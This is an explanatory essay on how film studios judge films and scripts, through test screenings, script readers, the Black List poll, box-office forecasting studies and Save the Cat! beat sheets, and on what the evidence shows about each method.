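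Paramount reshot the last eight minutes. In the new ending, Alex attacks Beth in the bathroom, Dan holds Alex under the bathwater until she seems dead, and Beth shoots her when she rears up again. Glenn Close, who played Alex, had loved the original ending and thought of the character as "more suicidal than psychotic". She recalled in Stylist's *Fatal Attraction's harrowing alternate ending completely changes the film* that she fought the reshoot for two weeks. The score rose by 25 points, Goetz told Maytum, and the film grossed hundreds of millions of dollars.

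Lyne and Goetz give different accounts of the decision. Lyne says in ScreenCrush that he made the change after three screenings, for purely dramatic reasons. Goetz says that Lyne didn't want the change but Michael Douglas, who played Dan, did, because he understood what a higher score could be worth. According to Cheat Sheet, the studio paid Lyne $1.5 million to film the new ending. Lyne may well have agreed that the old ending fell flat and still needed persuading about the new one. Everyone in the room could see that the audience was disappointed, but a shooting was only one possible remedy, which Mancuso worked out from the applause.

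*Little Shop of Horrors* has a better-documented test-screening score. It is a musical about Seymour, a shy florist, and a talking plant that eats people. In the stage show, the plant kills Seymour and Audrey, the woman he loves, and wins. The director, Frank Oz, and the writer, Howard Ashman, wanted to keep this ending, but their producer, David Geffen, warned them that a film could not kill its two leads. They shot a 23-minute finale in which giant plants wreck New York. Oz says in the Los Angeles Times article *'Little Shop's' First Ending Gets Swallowed Up Again* that the model city cost a million dollars and took its builder six months.

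At the first preview, in San Jose, viewers applauded every song until the leads died, then sat in silence. Only 13 percent said they would recommend the film. Oz asked for another preview in Los Angeles and got about 16 percent, he told Entertainment Weekly (*Little Shop of Horrors*, 2012). With 300 people at each screening, chance could easily produce a three-point difference, so the second preview confirmed the first. Oz and Ashman then wrote and shot an ending in which the couple survive, and Oz said the scores "shot up because they lived".

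Oz told the Los Angeles Times that the studio would have hired another director if he had refused to change the ending. Years later he wrote to SlashFilm's *'Little Shop Of Horrors' Original Ending That Test Audiences Hated* to correct the impression that the studio had forced the change, which he said both sides had agreed on. Both accounts can be true, since he also said he understood why nobody could release a film with those scores. Even with the new ending, the film did only fair business. Oz guessed that people hadn't realized it was a funny musical, which is a marketing failure that no ending could have fixed.

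Viewers of both films got an outcome they had wished for, but this counts as pandering only if the makers gave up something they were aiming for. The new ending of *Fatal Attraction* was a success for Paramount, which wanted a thriller that people would recommend, but a serious loss for Close, who wanted a truthful portrait of a suicidal woman. *Little Shop of Horrors* is the clearer case of pandering, because its director and writer both wanted the original ending and gave it up for a better test score.

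Even so, Oz came to think that the audience had taught him something. He told Entertainment Weekly that on stage the dead leads come back to take a bow, while in a film "they're gone". The ending felt like a dark joke in the theater, but on screen it left audiences grieving. On this view, the original finale wasn't having its intended effect, and the previews revealed a real problem. The happy ending removed the grief but didn't restore the dark humor.

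Many changes of this kind are small. In an early cut of the comedy *Anchorman* (2004), the hero's dog died after someone kicked it off a bridge. The filmmakers changed the film so that the dog survives, and the score rose. In *The War of the Roses* (1989), one spouse in a bitter divorce makes the other believe that a pet dog has ended up as food. In Goetz's telling, he and Farrell insisted on a shot of the dog alive and wagging its tail, and that film's score rose too. Because of test audiences, the heroine of *Pretty in Pink* (1986) ends up with the handsome, rich boy instead of her devoted friend. Test audiences sometimes find a film too sweet, as they did with the ending of *Big Daddy* (1999), and the filmmakers added a rowdy party.

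### *Blade Runner* and *The Magnificent Ambersons*

Changes to Ridley Scott's *Blade Runner* (1982) fixed a problem and also gave the film a happier ending. The film follows Deckard, a policeman played by Harrison Ford, who hunts artificial humans in a ruined Los Angeles. Two of the investors, Jerry Perenchio and Bud Yorkin, had agreed to pay any costs over budget, which also gave them effective control of the final cut (Turan, 1992, *Blade Runner 2*).

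*Blade Runner* previewed in Denver on March 5 and in Dallas on March 6, 1982, in a cut that had almost no narration and no happy ending. Many viewers could not follow the plot. According to SlashFilm's *Blade Runner's Ending Wasn't The Only Reason Harrison Ford Hated His Voiceovers*, Scott had watched his own cut, thought it marvelous and asked his editor what it meant. For the release in June, the filmmakers added narration by Ford throughout to clear up the confusion, and a new ending that gave Deckard a hopeful future.

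*Blade Runner* already had some narration before its public previews in Denver and Dallas, although the narration is usually attributed to baffled audiences there. Giant Freakin Robot's *Blade Runner Screening Notes Reveal The Studio Execs Were Not Happy* describes notes that Perenchio and Yorkin's company made in January 1982, two months before the previews, including the remark that the film "gets worse every screening". Ford later read some of these notes aloud, and Den of Geek quotes one in which the writer asks why the voice-over is so terrible. The financiers were already unhappy, and the previews probably strengthened their side of an argument that had begun before any audience was involved.

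The previews of Welles's second film, *The Magnificent Ambersons* (1942), left a much fuller record. The film follows the decline of a rich Midwestern family. Welles had lost the control he enjoyed on *Citizen Kane*, because a new contract allowed RKO to cut the film as it liked after the first preview. In March 1942 he was filming in Brazil, and the studio had a rough cut of 131 minutes. RKO's president, George Schaefer, watched it on March 16 and ordered a preview for the next evening. A second preview followed two days later.

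| | Pomona, March 17 | Pasadena, March 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Mostly teenagers, who had just watched a light musical | Chosen by the filmmakers as a different type of audience |
| Version | Included a large cut that Welles had ordered from Brazil; omitted an accident scene | Most of Welles's cut restored, accident scene back; factory and bathroom scenes out |
| Cards in the archive's sample | 130 | 85 |
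| Positive cards | 58 (45 percent) | 67 (79 percent) |

*Correspondence & Press* contains the letters, telegrams and samples of cards. TCM reports a separate count by the critic Jonathan Rosenbaum, who found that 53 of 125 cards from Pomona, or 42 percent, were positive. The description of the Pomona crowd comes from Stars and Letters' *We have got to get away from "arty" pictures* (2018).

Opinions on the Pomona cards were far apart. One viewer called the film the worst they had ever seen, and another called it the best. Several admirers predicted that the general public would be unable to appreciate it. A studio that looked only at the share of positive cards would have missed how strongly both admirers and detractors felt.

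Schaefer was in the cinema and could judge the reaction without the cards. He wrote to Welles that in 28 years in the business he had never seen an audience behave like that. People laughed in the wrong places and talked back to the screen. Robert Wise, the editor, sent Welles a scene-by-scene report, which French reprints in *The Memos Part VI*. Wise reported that viewers laughed at a shot of a mourner filing past a coffin and mimicked a distraught aunt, and that too many walked out at both previews. But he wrote that the dinner scene "played beautifully", and he blamed the restlessness mainly on length and slow pace. Some of the criticism came from people other than bored teenagers. Joseph Cotten, a leading actor in the film and a close friend of Welles, was also dissatisfied, especially with the ending.

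Schaefer knew that the Pasadena screening had gone better, but he gave more weight to Pomona because younger people bought most of the tickets and RKO had over a million dollars invested in the film. He also admitted that only a small percentage of the audience filled in cards. Jim Lane's Cinedrome (2012) notes that Charles Koerner, the new head of production, wanted all RKO features to run about 90 minutes, so the film would probably have lost a good deal of footage whatever the audience thought.

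RKO released *The Magnificent Ambersons* at 88 minutes with a new ending, and destroyed the footage it had cut. The film lost money, as *Citizen Kane* had, and TCM doubts that the changes improved the receipts. Critics now regard even the shortened film as a classic.

RKO shortened the film to fix its pace, which Wise had wanted to do before any preview, though with far smaller cuts. The new ending softened a story that viewers found gloomy. It is hard to attribute either decision to the score, since the two samples combined had 125 positive cards out of 215, or 58 percent. Schaefer acted on one terrible preview and his fears for the investment. People who review a score before acting on it can correct a misleading number, but here Schaefer chose the worse of two conflicting results and the studio cut the film accordingly.

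### Low scores and later success

The best-known hits that tested badly are television shows. In 1989 an NBC research report rated the pilot of *Seinfeld* "weak", and the network at first ordered only four more episodes. The series ran for nine seasons. The pilot of *Batman* did badly with ABC's test audiences in 1965, but the network's autumn schedule was failing, so it put the show on the air in January 1966 anyway. *Batman* quickly became one of the most popular programs in the country.

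These examples show that a low score can be wrong, but not how often. Networks drop most pilots that test badly, so nobody finds out how many would have succeeded. The tested work can also differ from the one that succeeds. For example, Elaine, one of the four main characters of *Seinfeld*, does not appear in the pilot.

*Blade Runner* has a similar complication. Warner Bros. found a print of the cut it had previewed in 1982, and opened a director's cut in 60 cities in 1992. By then the film was famous, and people had come to love it in the version with the narration and the happy ending. The revival shows that Scott's version had an audience in 1992, but not that the Denver and Dallas audiences had misjudged what the public would accept ten years earlier.

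Low scores are probably wrong more often for films with a small intended audience. Keegan told On the Media that testing works best for films that many kinds of people will see. Her example of a poor candidate was *Shame* (2011), a drama about sex addiction, which a roomful of people chosen only by age and neighborhood would probably not embrace. A film like that needs only a small audience, and if the recruiter doesn't find those people, the screening will measure the wrong reaction.

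### Accusations against National Research Group

A studio that acts on a score also has to trust the company that reports it. For years, Farrell faced accusations that NRG doctored figures and manipulated demographic information to please its clients, which he steadfastly denied. The Los Angeles Times' report on his resignation, *Influential Movie Market Researcher Quits His Post*, quoted Tom Sherak, a studio executive who had known him for more than 20 years, calling the charge "absolutely ridiculous."

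Critics also saw a conflict of interest, because one company worked for all the major studios. Sid Ganis, a former head of marketing at Paramount, told the Los Angeles Times that executives knew Farrell and Paura might be doing "a bit of a sell job" and allowed for that when they read the findings. His remark shows that at least one important client corrected for a bias whose size he could only guess, but it doesn't prove that anyone altered data.

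The people accused of cheating were the ones measuring audience reaction, who depended on repeat business from the studios they worked for. If the accusations were true, this was a less expected kind of cheating than a director filling the seats with friends.

NRG also made some bad forecasts. It predicted that *The Patriot* would beat *The Perfect Storm* over the July 4 weekend in 2000, but *The Perfect Storm* earned almost twice as much. In the spring of 2002, its forecast for the animated film *Ice Age* was off by tens of millions of dollars. These errors are weak evidence about test screenings, because the forecasts came from tracking polls. Tracking polls measure whether people who have not seen a film have heard of it and intend to go, while test screenings measure whether people who have just watched it liked it. Good advertising can raise a bad film's tracking numbers, and a good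 film with a poor campaign can test well but sell few tickets when it opens.

Farrell's comments on the forecasts also suggest that forecasters sometimes had a reason to guess low rather than flatter. He said nobody really screamed at him if a film earned more than NRG had predicted, but the studio had a real complaint if it earned less. Paura said that market research was never meant to forecast openings, and that NRG had started doing so only because clients wanted the numbers.

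### How much the cases prove

The films in these stories are a biased sample. People remember *Fatal Attraction* because the change was dramatic and the film was a hit. Goetz told Maytum that he chose the examples in his book because they made his points most clearly. He also said in that interview that he had told filmmakers to leave a film alone fewer than ten times in 7,000. Nearly every tested film therefore came with advice to change something, and the great majority of those changes have never been publicly described.

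A more basic difficulty is that nobody can observe what a discarded version would have earned. Goetz has estimated this for *Fatal Attraction*. He told Maytum that with the old ending the film would have made $50 million or $75 million worldwide, and he told the Rutgers Foundation that it would not have made half of what it did. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but on total receipts of $300 million, the new ending would account for at least three quarters by the first and a little over half by the second. Goetz, who sells test screenings for a living, offers no calculation for either.

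The rise in a film's score after a change is better evidence, since somebody measured it. Even so, part of any rise would probably have happened anyway. Studios order reshoots after bad screenings, and a bad screening is partly bad luck, so the next one tends to go better even if the film stays the same. But with 300 people at each screening, chance differences between audiences would rarely move a score by more than about eight points, so they can't explain a rise of 25.

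A different kind of audience could explain a change that large. *The Magnificent Ambersons* went from 45 to 79 percent positive in two days, a bigger jump than *Fatal Attraction*'s. The two previews showed different versions of the film, but neither had the happier ending that RKO later added, and much of the gap probably came from who was in the audience and what they had just watched. Modern recruiting reduces this problem by setting the mix of viewers in advance, which is one reason to trust a present-day comparison of two cuts more than a comparison of two sneak previews from 1942.

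Testing pays only if higher scores also lead to higher receipts, and the results are mixed. *Fatal Attraction* gained 25 points and became a huge hit. *Little Shop of Horrors* rose a great deal from 13 percent but did only fair business. Conventional wisdom holds that one mainstream film in four makes a profit, and Goetz says it would be three in four if studios gave the audience more attention. His claim covers testing ideas and setting budgets as well as screenings, and Marich reports it without a list of films or a method.

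Goetz admitted to Maytum that when the makers of an animated film renamed it *Despicable Me*, he objected that nobody would know what the title meant. The film was a great success, and he now can't imagine it under any other name.

To determine how well test scores predict box-office receipts, a researcher would need both figures for many films, including some that tested badly but that the studio released unchanged. The researcher would also have to account for advertising budgets and the number of cinemas, because a studio that sees a high score may spend more on the release and so increase receipts. The testing companies have the scores, since they compare each new film with earlier ones. But NRG kept its reports confidential, so outsiders have had to rely mostly on the films that people chose to talk about.

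## Studies of script coverage and screenplay scoring

The evidence on scripts is better than the evidence on test screenings because researchers could study whole groups of scripts, including those of films that flopped. They have obtained grades for thousands of scripts, the scripts of hundreds of released films, and two decades of results from a poll of film executives.

### Why readers reject most scripts

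Script readers work for studios, agencies and producers. In *Scriptnotes, Ep 120*, an episode of their podcast, the screenwriters August and Mazin (2013) describe reading as a classic first job in the film business that sometimes pays badly. John August was a reader at the studio TriStar.

Readers don't use a formula to turn their grades into a verdict, and they usually know what their employer is looking for. A "consider" can mean that the script is good but wrong for this company, that it is clumsily written but the kind of film the company wants, or that the executive should hire the writer for something else. Anyone who sees only the verdict has to guess which of these the reader meant.

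August and Mazin discussed figures from an anonymous reader who had covered 300 scripts for five companies. The reader recommended eight, gave 89 a "consider" and passed on the other 203. August had recommended four scripts out of 110 at TriStar, and his superiors challenged him over all four. An executive spends several hours of a weekend on a recommended script, and the reader takes the blame if it turns out to be bad. Readers rarely hear about a script they wrongly rejected, because the company is unlikely to look at it again. They therefore have a reason to reject more scripts than they would on merit alone.

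The reader was probably the last person at the company to open two-thirds of the scripts in that sample. A writer who wants to reach moviegoers has to please the reader first, even where the reader's tastes differ from the audience's, and some businesses now sell help with this. *Negotiated Pipelines to Screenwriting Work on The Black List* (Twarog, 2023) describes a website where writers pay $30 a month to post a script and $100 for each evaluation by a paid reader. Executives search the site for free. It ranks scripts by score and shows writers how their scores compare with the average and the cutoff for the top list.

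Writers on the site often buy several evaluations to raise their scores. Revising between evaluations may improve the script, but each reader's score also has its own error, so a writer who keeps buying evaluations will eventually get a generous score even without changing the draft.

### What goes with a high score

Stephen Follows, a film data researcher, studied what readers reward in 12,309 feature scripts that writers had entered in competitions or sent in for reports. The company ScreenCraft supplied the scores, which professional readers had given to each script overall and to components such as plot, characterization and voice. Follows measured how closely each component's score correlated with the overall score.

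Characterization, plot and style had the strongest correlations. Formatting, originality and the hook (the idea that sells the story) had some of the weakest. The order varied by genre, with catharsis mattering most in family films and plot in action films, according to Follows's summary of the results.

He also used software to rate the mood of each script's language from −1, entirely negative, to 1, entirely positive. Dramas rated between 0.20 and 0.25 scored an average of 4.68 out of 10, while darker ones, rated between −0.20 and −0.15, averaged 5.85. Happier scripts scored lower in almost every genre, but higher in comedy. Length made little difference between 90 and 130 pages, but scores dropped sharply outside that range. Scripts with more than fifteen flashbacks scored lower than those with few or none.

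These correlations describe only readers, and even then they need careful interpretation. The same person gave the component scores and the overall score, and a reader who enjoys a script may mark everything up. A high correlation for characterization therefore doesn't prove that the characters made the reader like the script. The low correlation for originality means that a script's originality grade was a relatively poor guide to its overall grade, not that original scripts scored badly. That is still discouraging for a studio that hopes its readers will find something new.

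The larger limit is that the scripts were unproduced, so the data include no audiences or receipts that could show whether the readers were right. Follows likewise writes that the results show "what readers think a good script contains".

One of Follows's findings shows that treating a correlation as advice can mislead. Scripts written in Final Draft, a paid program, averaged 5.3, and scripts written in Celtx averaged 4.7. Follows explains that Celtx is free and attracts more beginners, and nobody would expect to gain 0.6 points by buying new software. Some of his other results are easier to misread. Scripts finished close to a competition deadline scored worse, probably because their writers had rushed them. A writer who finished early and left the script untouched until the deadline would match the pattern of the better scripts without having improved the script.

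### A poll of executives

The Black List began as a way for executives to find scripts. In December 2005 Franklin Leonard, then a junior executive, emailed 90 others from an anonymous address to ask for their favorite unproduced scripts of the year. He sent them the ranked results (Harvard Magazine's *The Outsiders’ Insider*) and has repeated the poll every year since. The website that Twarog studied belongs to the same company, but its scores come from paid readers and play no part in the poll.

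*Judgment Aggregation in Creative Production* (Luo, Macher and Wahlen, 2021) compared scripts on the list with similar unlisted scripts. Listed scripts were substantially more likely to reach release, and among released films with similar investment, those from the list earned more. In his later article on the list, Follows reports that listed scripts were about twice as likely to be produced, and that the resulting films earned about 90 percent more at the box office than comparable films with the same budget.

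The result for receipts is the better evidence that executives can recognize a promising script. Appearing on the list may itself help a script get made, because producers read it. Publicity among executives is a less likely explanation for higher receipts, because few ticket buyers know or care whether a film's script was on the list.

Scripts by less experienced writers were more likely than those by established writers to make the poll's list, and ranked higher when they did. Among these newer writers, listed scripts were also more likely to be released than unlisted ones. Yet even their top-ranked scripts were far less likely to be released than scripts by experienced writers.

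Luo and colleagues think the newer writers did well in the vote because more of the voters had read their scripts. Suppose 60 executives read one script and 20% of them love it, while ten read another and 80% of them love it. The first script gets 12 votes and the second gets 8. The researchers could not observe who had read which scripts, so they could not correct the ranking for differences in readership.

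The voters also have no standard criteria. This makes a vote hard to interpret, but it may make the poll harder for writers to target, since they would have to guess what will excite many executives with different tastes.

#### Finding talent or launching it

*Does the Black List find talent or launch it?* (Follows, 2026) traced all 1,901 scripts listed from 2005 to 2025. Producers had made 576 of them, or 30 percent. That share will probably rise, because the median film took three years from listing to release and the newest scripts have had little time.

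Of the films from the list, 55 percent beat the median film of the period on both worldwide receipts and audience rating. Follows compares this with 25 percent for a random group, but that figure is correct only if ratings and receipts are unrelated. If higher-rated films also tend to earn more, over 25 percent of all films will be above both medians, and the list's advantage is smaller than it looks. The comparison also doesn't adjust for budgets. The typical film from the list was rated 6.5 out of 10, slightly above the 6.3 for films of the period overall.

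To test whether the list helps careers, Follows matched each writer on it with one who had never been listed but had a film released in the same year and a similar number of earlier credits. Over the next five years, the listed writers' output grew by a factor of 2.15 and the others' by 1.96, so most of the rise would probably have happened without the list. Follows puts the listed writers' lead in output at roughly 18 percent, though the two factors differ by about 10 percent.

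Even this small lead may not be caused by the list. A reader of the article objected that writers get onto the list because executives are already excited about them, and that matching on past credits does not account for this excitement. The objection is strong, because the poll measures that excitement. Leonard told Follows that he had never believed the list makes careers, and called it a catalyst that gets good scripts read.

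### Forecasting a film's receipts from its script

The marketing researchers Jehoshua Eliashberg, Sam Hui and John Zhang looked for a way to predict, before shooting begins, how much money a film will make. Their 2007 study covered 281 films released from 2001 to 2004. They could find only 52 of the scripts, so they used long plot summaries that fans had posted online. Three people with training in film read each summary and answered 22 yes-or-no questions drawn from screenwriting manuals, such as whether the hero is sympathetic and whether the ending is a surprise. Software counted the words and sentences in the summaries.

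Eliashberg and colleagues fitted their model to 200 of the films and tested it on the other 81. The model averaged the predictions of 1,000 decision trees, each of which sorts films by a series of questions, such as whether a film is an action film and, if so, whether its story is logical. It predicted return on investment, which they defined as the studio's 55 percent share of American ticket sales minus the budget, divided by the budget.

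The model correctly placed 50 of the 81 test films, or 61.7 percent, above or below the median return. Always guessing the more common group would have been right about 51 percent of the time. Someone tossing a coin for each film would do as well about once in 40 attempts, so the model probably did better than chance, though not by a wide margin.

The model's mistakes were mostly underestimates. Of the 22 films it placed above the median, 16 belonged there. But it placed 25 of the 41 better performers below the median, so a studio that used it as a filter would have turned down most of them. It did better at choosing a group of films. The 30 films with the highest forecasts had a combined return of 5.1 percent, while 30 films picked at random lost 18.6 percent on average.

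The study also shows why forecasts need testing on new films. On the 200 films used to fit it, the model explained 48 percent of the variation in returns, measured on a logarithmic scale. On the other 81, its squared error was only 9 percent lower than if it had predicted the same average return for every film.

#### Tests on real scripts

The team later worked with actual shooting scripts. *Green-lighting Movie Scripts* (Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang, 2010) analyzed 200 of them, repeatedly fitting the model to nine-tenths of the films and testing it on the rest. *Assessing Box Office Performance Using Movie Scripts* (Eliashberg, Hui and Zhang, 2014) used 300, fitting the model to 265 films released by 2008 and testing it on 35 later ones.

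The 2014 method imitates studio executives, who usually estimate a script's prospects from five to ten similar past films. The researchers measured similarity by genre, budget and many features of the script, weighted some features more than others, and averaged the results of the closest matches.

Both papers report squared errors in the logarithm of American box-office revenue. Taking the square root and undoing the logarithm gives the typical error as a multiple. An error of 2 means the forecast was typically double or half the actual revenue.

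| Test | Forecasting method | Squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, 200 films | The 2007 method | 0.95 | 2.6 times |
| | Budget alone | 0.94 | 2.6 times |
| | New model, script and budget | 0.87 | 2.5 times |
| 2014, 35 films | Ordinary regression | 0.66 | 2.2 times |
| | Past films of similar genre and budget | 0.54 | 2.1 times |
| | Past films with similar scripts, weighted | 0.38 | 1.9 times |

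On real scripts, the 2007 method did no better than a forecast from the budget alone. The newer methods improved on the simple ones, but their errors are still large. If the 2014 model forecasts $100 million for a film, the film could easily take in $54 million or $186 million.

The 2010 model also gave a range for each forecast, and for two unproduced scripts the range included both a disaster and a hit. The model gave the script with a $15 million budget a 90 percent chance of receipts between $0.6 million and $39.1 million. It gave the script with a $50 million budget the same chance of receipts between $2.8 million and $182.9 million.

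Small improvements can still be valuable to a studio that makes many films. The ten test films that the 2014 model ranked highest earned 135 percent more than their budgets, compared with 76 percent more for ten chosen by genre and budget. These figures count all ticket revenue. If the studio kept 55 percent of it, as in the 2007 study, the returns would be about 29 percent and minus 3 percent. Ten films out of 35 are too few to say how often a studio would do so well.

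The human answers were a weak point in the 2010 study. Three readers answered each question, and the researchers measured their agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.79 on whether the story has a strong villain, but only 0.10 on whether the hero grows and 0.01 on whether the premise matters to audiences. If readers disagree this much about character growth, a single reader's grade for characterization may depend heavily on who reads the script.

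These studies included only scripts that had been made into films, which is their most serious limit. Scripts that reach production differ from the many that readers reject, so Eliashberg and colleagues warn against using their method for initial screening and recommend it for final decisions on borderline scripts. We can therefore learn little from the forecasts about coverage at the stage where most scripts fail.

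### From correlations to notes for writers

In 2013, the New York Times profiled Vinny Bruzzese, a former statistics professor whose company, Worldwide Motion Picture Group, was already selling studios advice based on correlations. The company charged up to $20,000 to evaluate a script. Analysts compared a draft's story and genre with those of released films, searched old focus group results and surveyed 1,500 potential moviegoers, according to the article, which ran in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *Solving equation of a hit film script, with data*. The client received a report of 20 to 30 pages with suggested changes.

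Bruzzese told the newspaper that bowling scenes tend to turn up in films that fail, so a writer should leave them out. He also said that horror films in which a demon picks its victim earn more on their opening weekend than those in which somebody summons the demon, so he advised, "get rid of that Ouija Board scene". By then, clients had quietly hired the company to analyze about 100 scripts.

The evidence that the advice worked was anecdotal. The producer Scott Steindorff, who had used the service on *The Lincoln Lawyer*, said it took much of the risk out of his work. An Oscar-winning writer, speaking anonymously, called the notes the best he had ever received on a draft. A production executive said the makers of *Abraham Lincoln: Vampire Hunter* had ignored some of the advice and the film flopped, but nobody knows how it would have done if they had followed all of it. The company also offered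 executives protection from blame if a film failed, which is worth paying for even if the forecasts are poor.

The same two screenwriters, August and Mazin (2013), answered the article in another episode of their podcast, *Scriptnotes, Ep 88*. They accepted that studios can learn from data on receipts, release dates and stars, but objected that script categories are arbitrary and the cases few. August suspected that the rule about demons might rest on only ten films, and Mazin recalled a Ouija board in *The Exorcist*, one of the most successful horror films ever made. Mazin also asked how moviegoers could know on the opening weekend whether anyone had summoned the demon.

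Chance alone will produce some rules of this kind. If an analyst checks 1,000 features unrelated to receipts and accepts any correlation that luck would produce one time in 20, about 50 will look meaningful. Eliashberg and colleagues plotted each reader question against box-office revenue and found no clear pattern for any question. In their models, the value of one feature depended on the others, which is a poor basis for a rule about a single scene.

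A correlation can also be real but useless as advice. Bowling scenes might be common in low-budget comedies that earn little because they have no stars and open in few cinemas, and cutting the scene would not change either of those causes. In an even clearer example, one of the 2007 model's three most relevant predictors was the share of passive sentences in the plot summary. Fans wrote those summaries after seeing the films, so a screenwriter could not have changed them.

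#### What happens when writers follow the rule

A feature stops helping anyone choose between scripts once writers aim for it. Suppose that 30 of 100 scripts are good, and that 24 of the good ones and 21 of the weak ones introduce their characters early. If a studio considers only the 45 scripts with early introductions, 53 percent of them are good. Once every writer learns the rule and moves the introductions forward, all 100 scripts pass the test, but still only 30 percent are good.

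The rule might also improve some scripts, since an early introduction can make a story easier to follow. If the change turned ten weak scripts into good ones, 40 of the 100 would be good. Audiences would benefit, but a studio would still need another way to find those 40.

Eliashberg and colleagues expected the objection that their approach would encourage formulaic writing. They replied that successful scripts share structural regularities that leave room for creativity, and they cited a 1999 study in which people who learned templates from successful advertisements generally became more creative. Advertisements contain far less story than feature films, so the result may not carry over to screenplays.

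The studies therefore give modest support for using scores to choose scripts, but hardly any for writing or revising scripts to score well. Follows, Luo and Eliashberg all compared scripts that already existed. None of them had writers revise some scripts to raise their scores, then asked new readers or audiences to judge those scripts alongside similar unrevised ones. Without that comparison, a satisfied client and a higher grade from the same reader are little evidence that the film would be better.

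#### Automated scoring

Script scoring is still sold as a service. Greenlight Coverage's *Marty Supreme* (2026), for example, contains a one-sentence summary, keywords and marks out of ten for components of the script, including 8.5 for character development. It is dated some months after the film's release, when the reviews and box-office receipts were already public, so a high mark is no evidence that the service can identify a good script in advance.

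Eliashberg and colleagues wrote in 2014 that "computers obviously cannot yet understand scripts", and they took more than two years to collect 300 scripts and have people answer the questions. A language model can now read a script and answer similar questions in minutes. Testing its forecasts is harder, because its training text may include articles about any film already released. A fair test would record the model's forecasts before release and later compare them with what the films earned. It would also need to include scripts that human readers rejected, which the earlier studies left out.

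Cheap scoring also lets writers revise a script to raise its score. At $100 for each human evaluation, few can afford more than a handful per script. With an automated scorer, a writer can test every change to a scene and keep whatever raises the score, much as a training algorithm adjusts a language model against a reward model. After several hundred such changes, the script may suit the scorer far better than it suits any audience.

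## Beat sheets and the question whether films became more alike

If every writer follows the same rules, their scripts may start to resemble each other. Critics have accused one book in particular, Blake Snyder's *Save the Cat!* (2005), of making Hollywood films more alike. It is the source of the best-known beat sheet. Such homogenization is a fall in the variety of films as a whole, so it can happen even if each film is good.

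People who complain that films are all the same may mean different things. They may mean that studios make more sequels and other films based on familiar material, that plots have become similar, that unrelated plots turn at the same minute, or that characters talk alike. Snyder's template mostly governs when events happen, so a rise in the number of sequels, for example, is not evidence of its influence.

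### The fifteen beats

In Flying Wrestler's *Save the Cat*, the screenwriter Erik Bork lists the beats in his own words, with target pages for a 110-page script. He matches twelve of them to the comedy *Legally Blonde* (2001).

| Beat | Page | What should happen | *Legally Blonde* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening image | 1 | The film sets its tone and shows life before the change | |
| Theme stated | 5 | A line of dialogue hints at what the story is about | |
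| Set-up | 1–10 | We meet the hero and see what her life lacks | Elle is a kind but naive member of a college sorority |
| Catalyst | 12 | An event upsets her life | Her boyfriend, Warner, leaves her |
| Debate | 12–25 | She hesitates and tries to fix things | She decides to get into Harvard Law School and starts work on it |
| Break into two | 25 | She enters an unfamiliar world | She arrives at Harvard |
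| B story | 30 | A second story begins, often a romance | She meets Paulette, who has her own trouble with men |
| Fun and games | 30–55 | The film delivers the scenes its premise promised | Warner's fiancée humiliates her, and Emmett helps her find her place |
| Midpoint | 55 | The stakes rise | She joins Warner on a big court case |
| Bad guys close in | 55–75 | Her problems get worse | The case goes badly, and her professor makes a pass at her |
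| All is lost | 75 | Hope seems gone | She is off the case and about to leave |
| Dark night of the soul | 75–85 | She takes in the defeat | She doubts that she ever belonged there |
| Break into three | 85 | She finds a new plan | Her friends help her get back on the case |
| Finale | 85–110 | She fights the last battle | She works to win the case and turns Warner down |
| Final image | 110 | We see her changed life | |

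*Legally Blonde* came out four years before Snyder's book, so its writers cannot have used it. Bork also matches the film's events to the beats without matching their timing, so his example shows that the film has most of the beats in the right order, but not that they come at the times Snyder wanted.

Bork treats the page numbers as approximate. He tells one reader that a beat six or seven pages from its target is fine, and advises writers of shorter scripts to scale the numbers down. He is stricter about the catalyst, because the audience doesn't yet care about the hero if it comes much before page 12 and may get impatient if it comes much later.

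This freedom makes the beats easy to find afterwards. Nine of the fifteen beats are each assigned to a single page. If an analyst accepts anything within six pages of a target, 79 of the 110 pages match at least one of these nine beats, so someone who picks out striking moments and then looks for a matching beat will usually succeed. A match is much less likely if the analyst first decides which event is the catalyst and then checks its page, because only 13 pages would count.

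The official Save the Cat! website has published beat sheets for *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the documentary *20 Days in Mariupol* and Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, from the 1840s. Either the beats describe nearly every story or a determined analyst can make them fit, so finding them in a recent blockbuster doesn't show that its writer used the book.

### Suderman's charge and Snyder's defenders

In 2013 the journalist Peter Suderman argued in Slate that Snyder's beat sheet had taken over Hollywood screenwriting. He wrote that earlier teachers such as Syd Field and Robert McKee had offered general advice about three acts, whereas Snyder supplied a recipe. Suderman claimed to find the beats in nearly every major release then in theaters, in order and at roughly the times Snyder prescribed.

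Suderman gave minute marks for a few of them. In *Gangster Squad*, a police chief lectures the hero about rules at minute seven, which Suderman counts as the statement of the theme, and a death marks the low point between minutes 75 and 80. In *Jack the Giant Slayer*, the theme comes at minute five and the catalyst at minute 12, and Jack goes up the beanstalk between minutes 25 and 30. These times closely match Snyder's beat sheet. But Suderman also counts a false victory 90 minutes into *Jack the Giant Slayer*, when Snyder's hero should already have lost all hope and found a new plan by page 85.

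Suderman's more interesting comparison is between *Jurassic Park* (1993), which has nearly all the beats but out of order and out of proportion, and *The Amazing Spider-Man* (2012), which follows them one by one. This is the right kind of evidence for a change over time, but it is only two films, and he chose them himself. He also concedes that *Star Wars*, *Die Hard* and *The Matrix* follow something like Snyder's path, and all three came out before Snyder's book.

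He wrote the article itself to the beat sheet, using every beat in order. The template helped him decide what to write next, but he cut some sections short and added material mainly to fit it, and he thought it made him less creative. His experience illustrates how a writer can start making choices to suit the template instead of the story, but one journalist's magazine article can't establish what happens to feature films.

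Snyder had died in 2009 and could not answer, but Suderman acknowledged that Snyder's book stresses that the beat sheet is a structure, not a formula, and that writers need only keep the proportions fairly close. Suderman argued that writers had turned it into a formula regardless of what Snyder intended. His evidence came from finished films, which don't directly show how their writers worked.

According to The Story Department's *About Screenwriting Rules [And The 3-Act Structure]*, the writers of *How to Train Your Dragon* (2010) followed Snyder's beat sheet, which horrified some people because critics had admired the film. The template evidently doesn't prevent a good film, but it could still reduce variety, since many good films can share one structure.

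Some people who read or write scripts for a living objected to Suderman's argument. The Bitter Script Reader's *Michael F-ing Bay* (2013) rejected the idea of blaming *Save the Cat!* for Hollywood's failings. Bork, in *How to Structure a Screenplay*, points out that Snyder derived his beats from existing films. He also thinks readers notice the beats mainly in weak scripts, where nothing else holds their attention, and overlook them in good ones. If he is right, professional readers will overestimate how often the template produces bad work.

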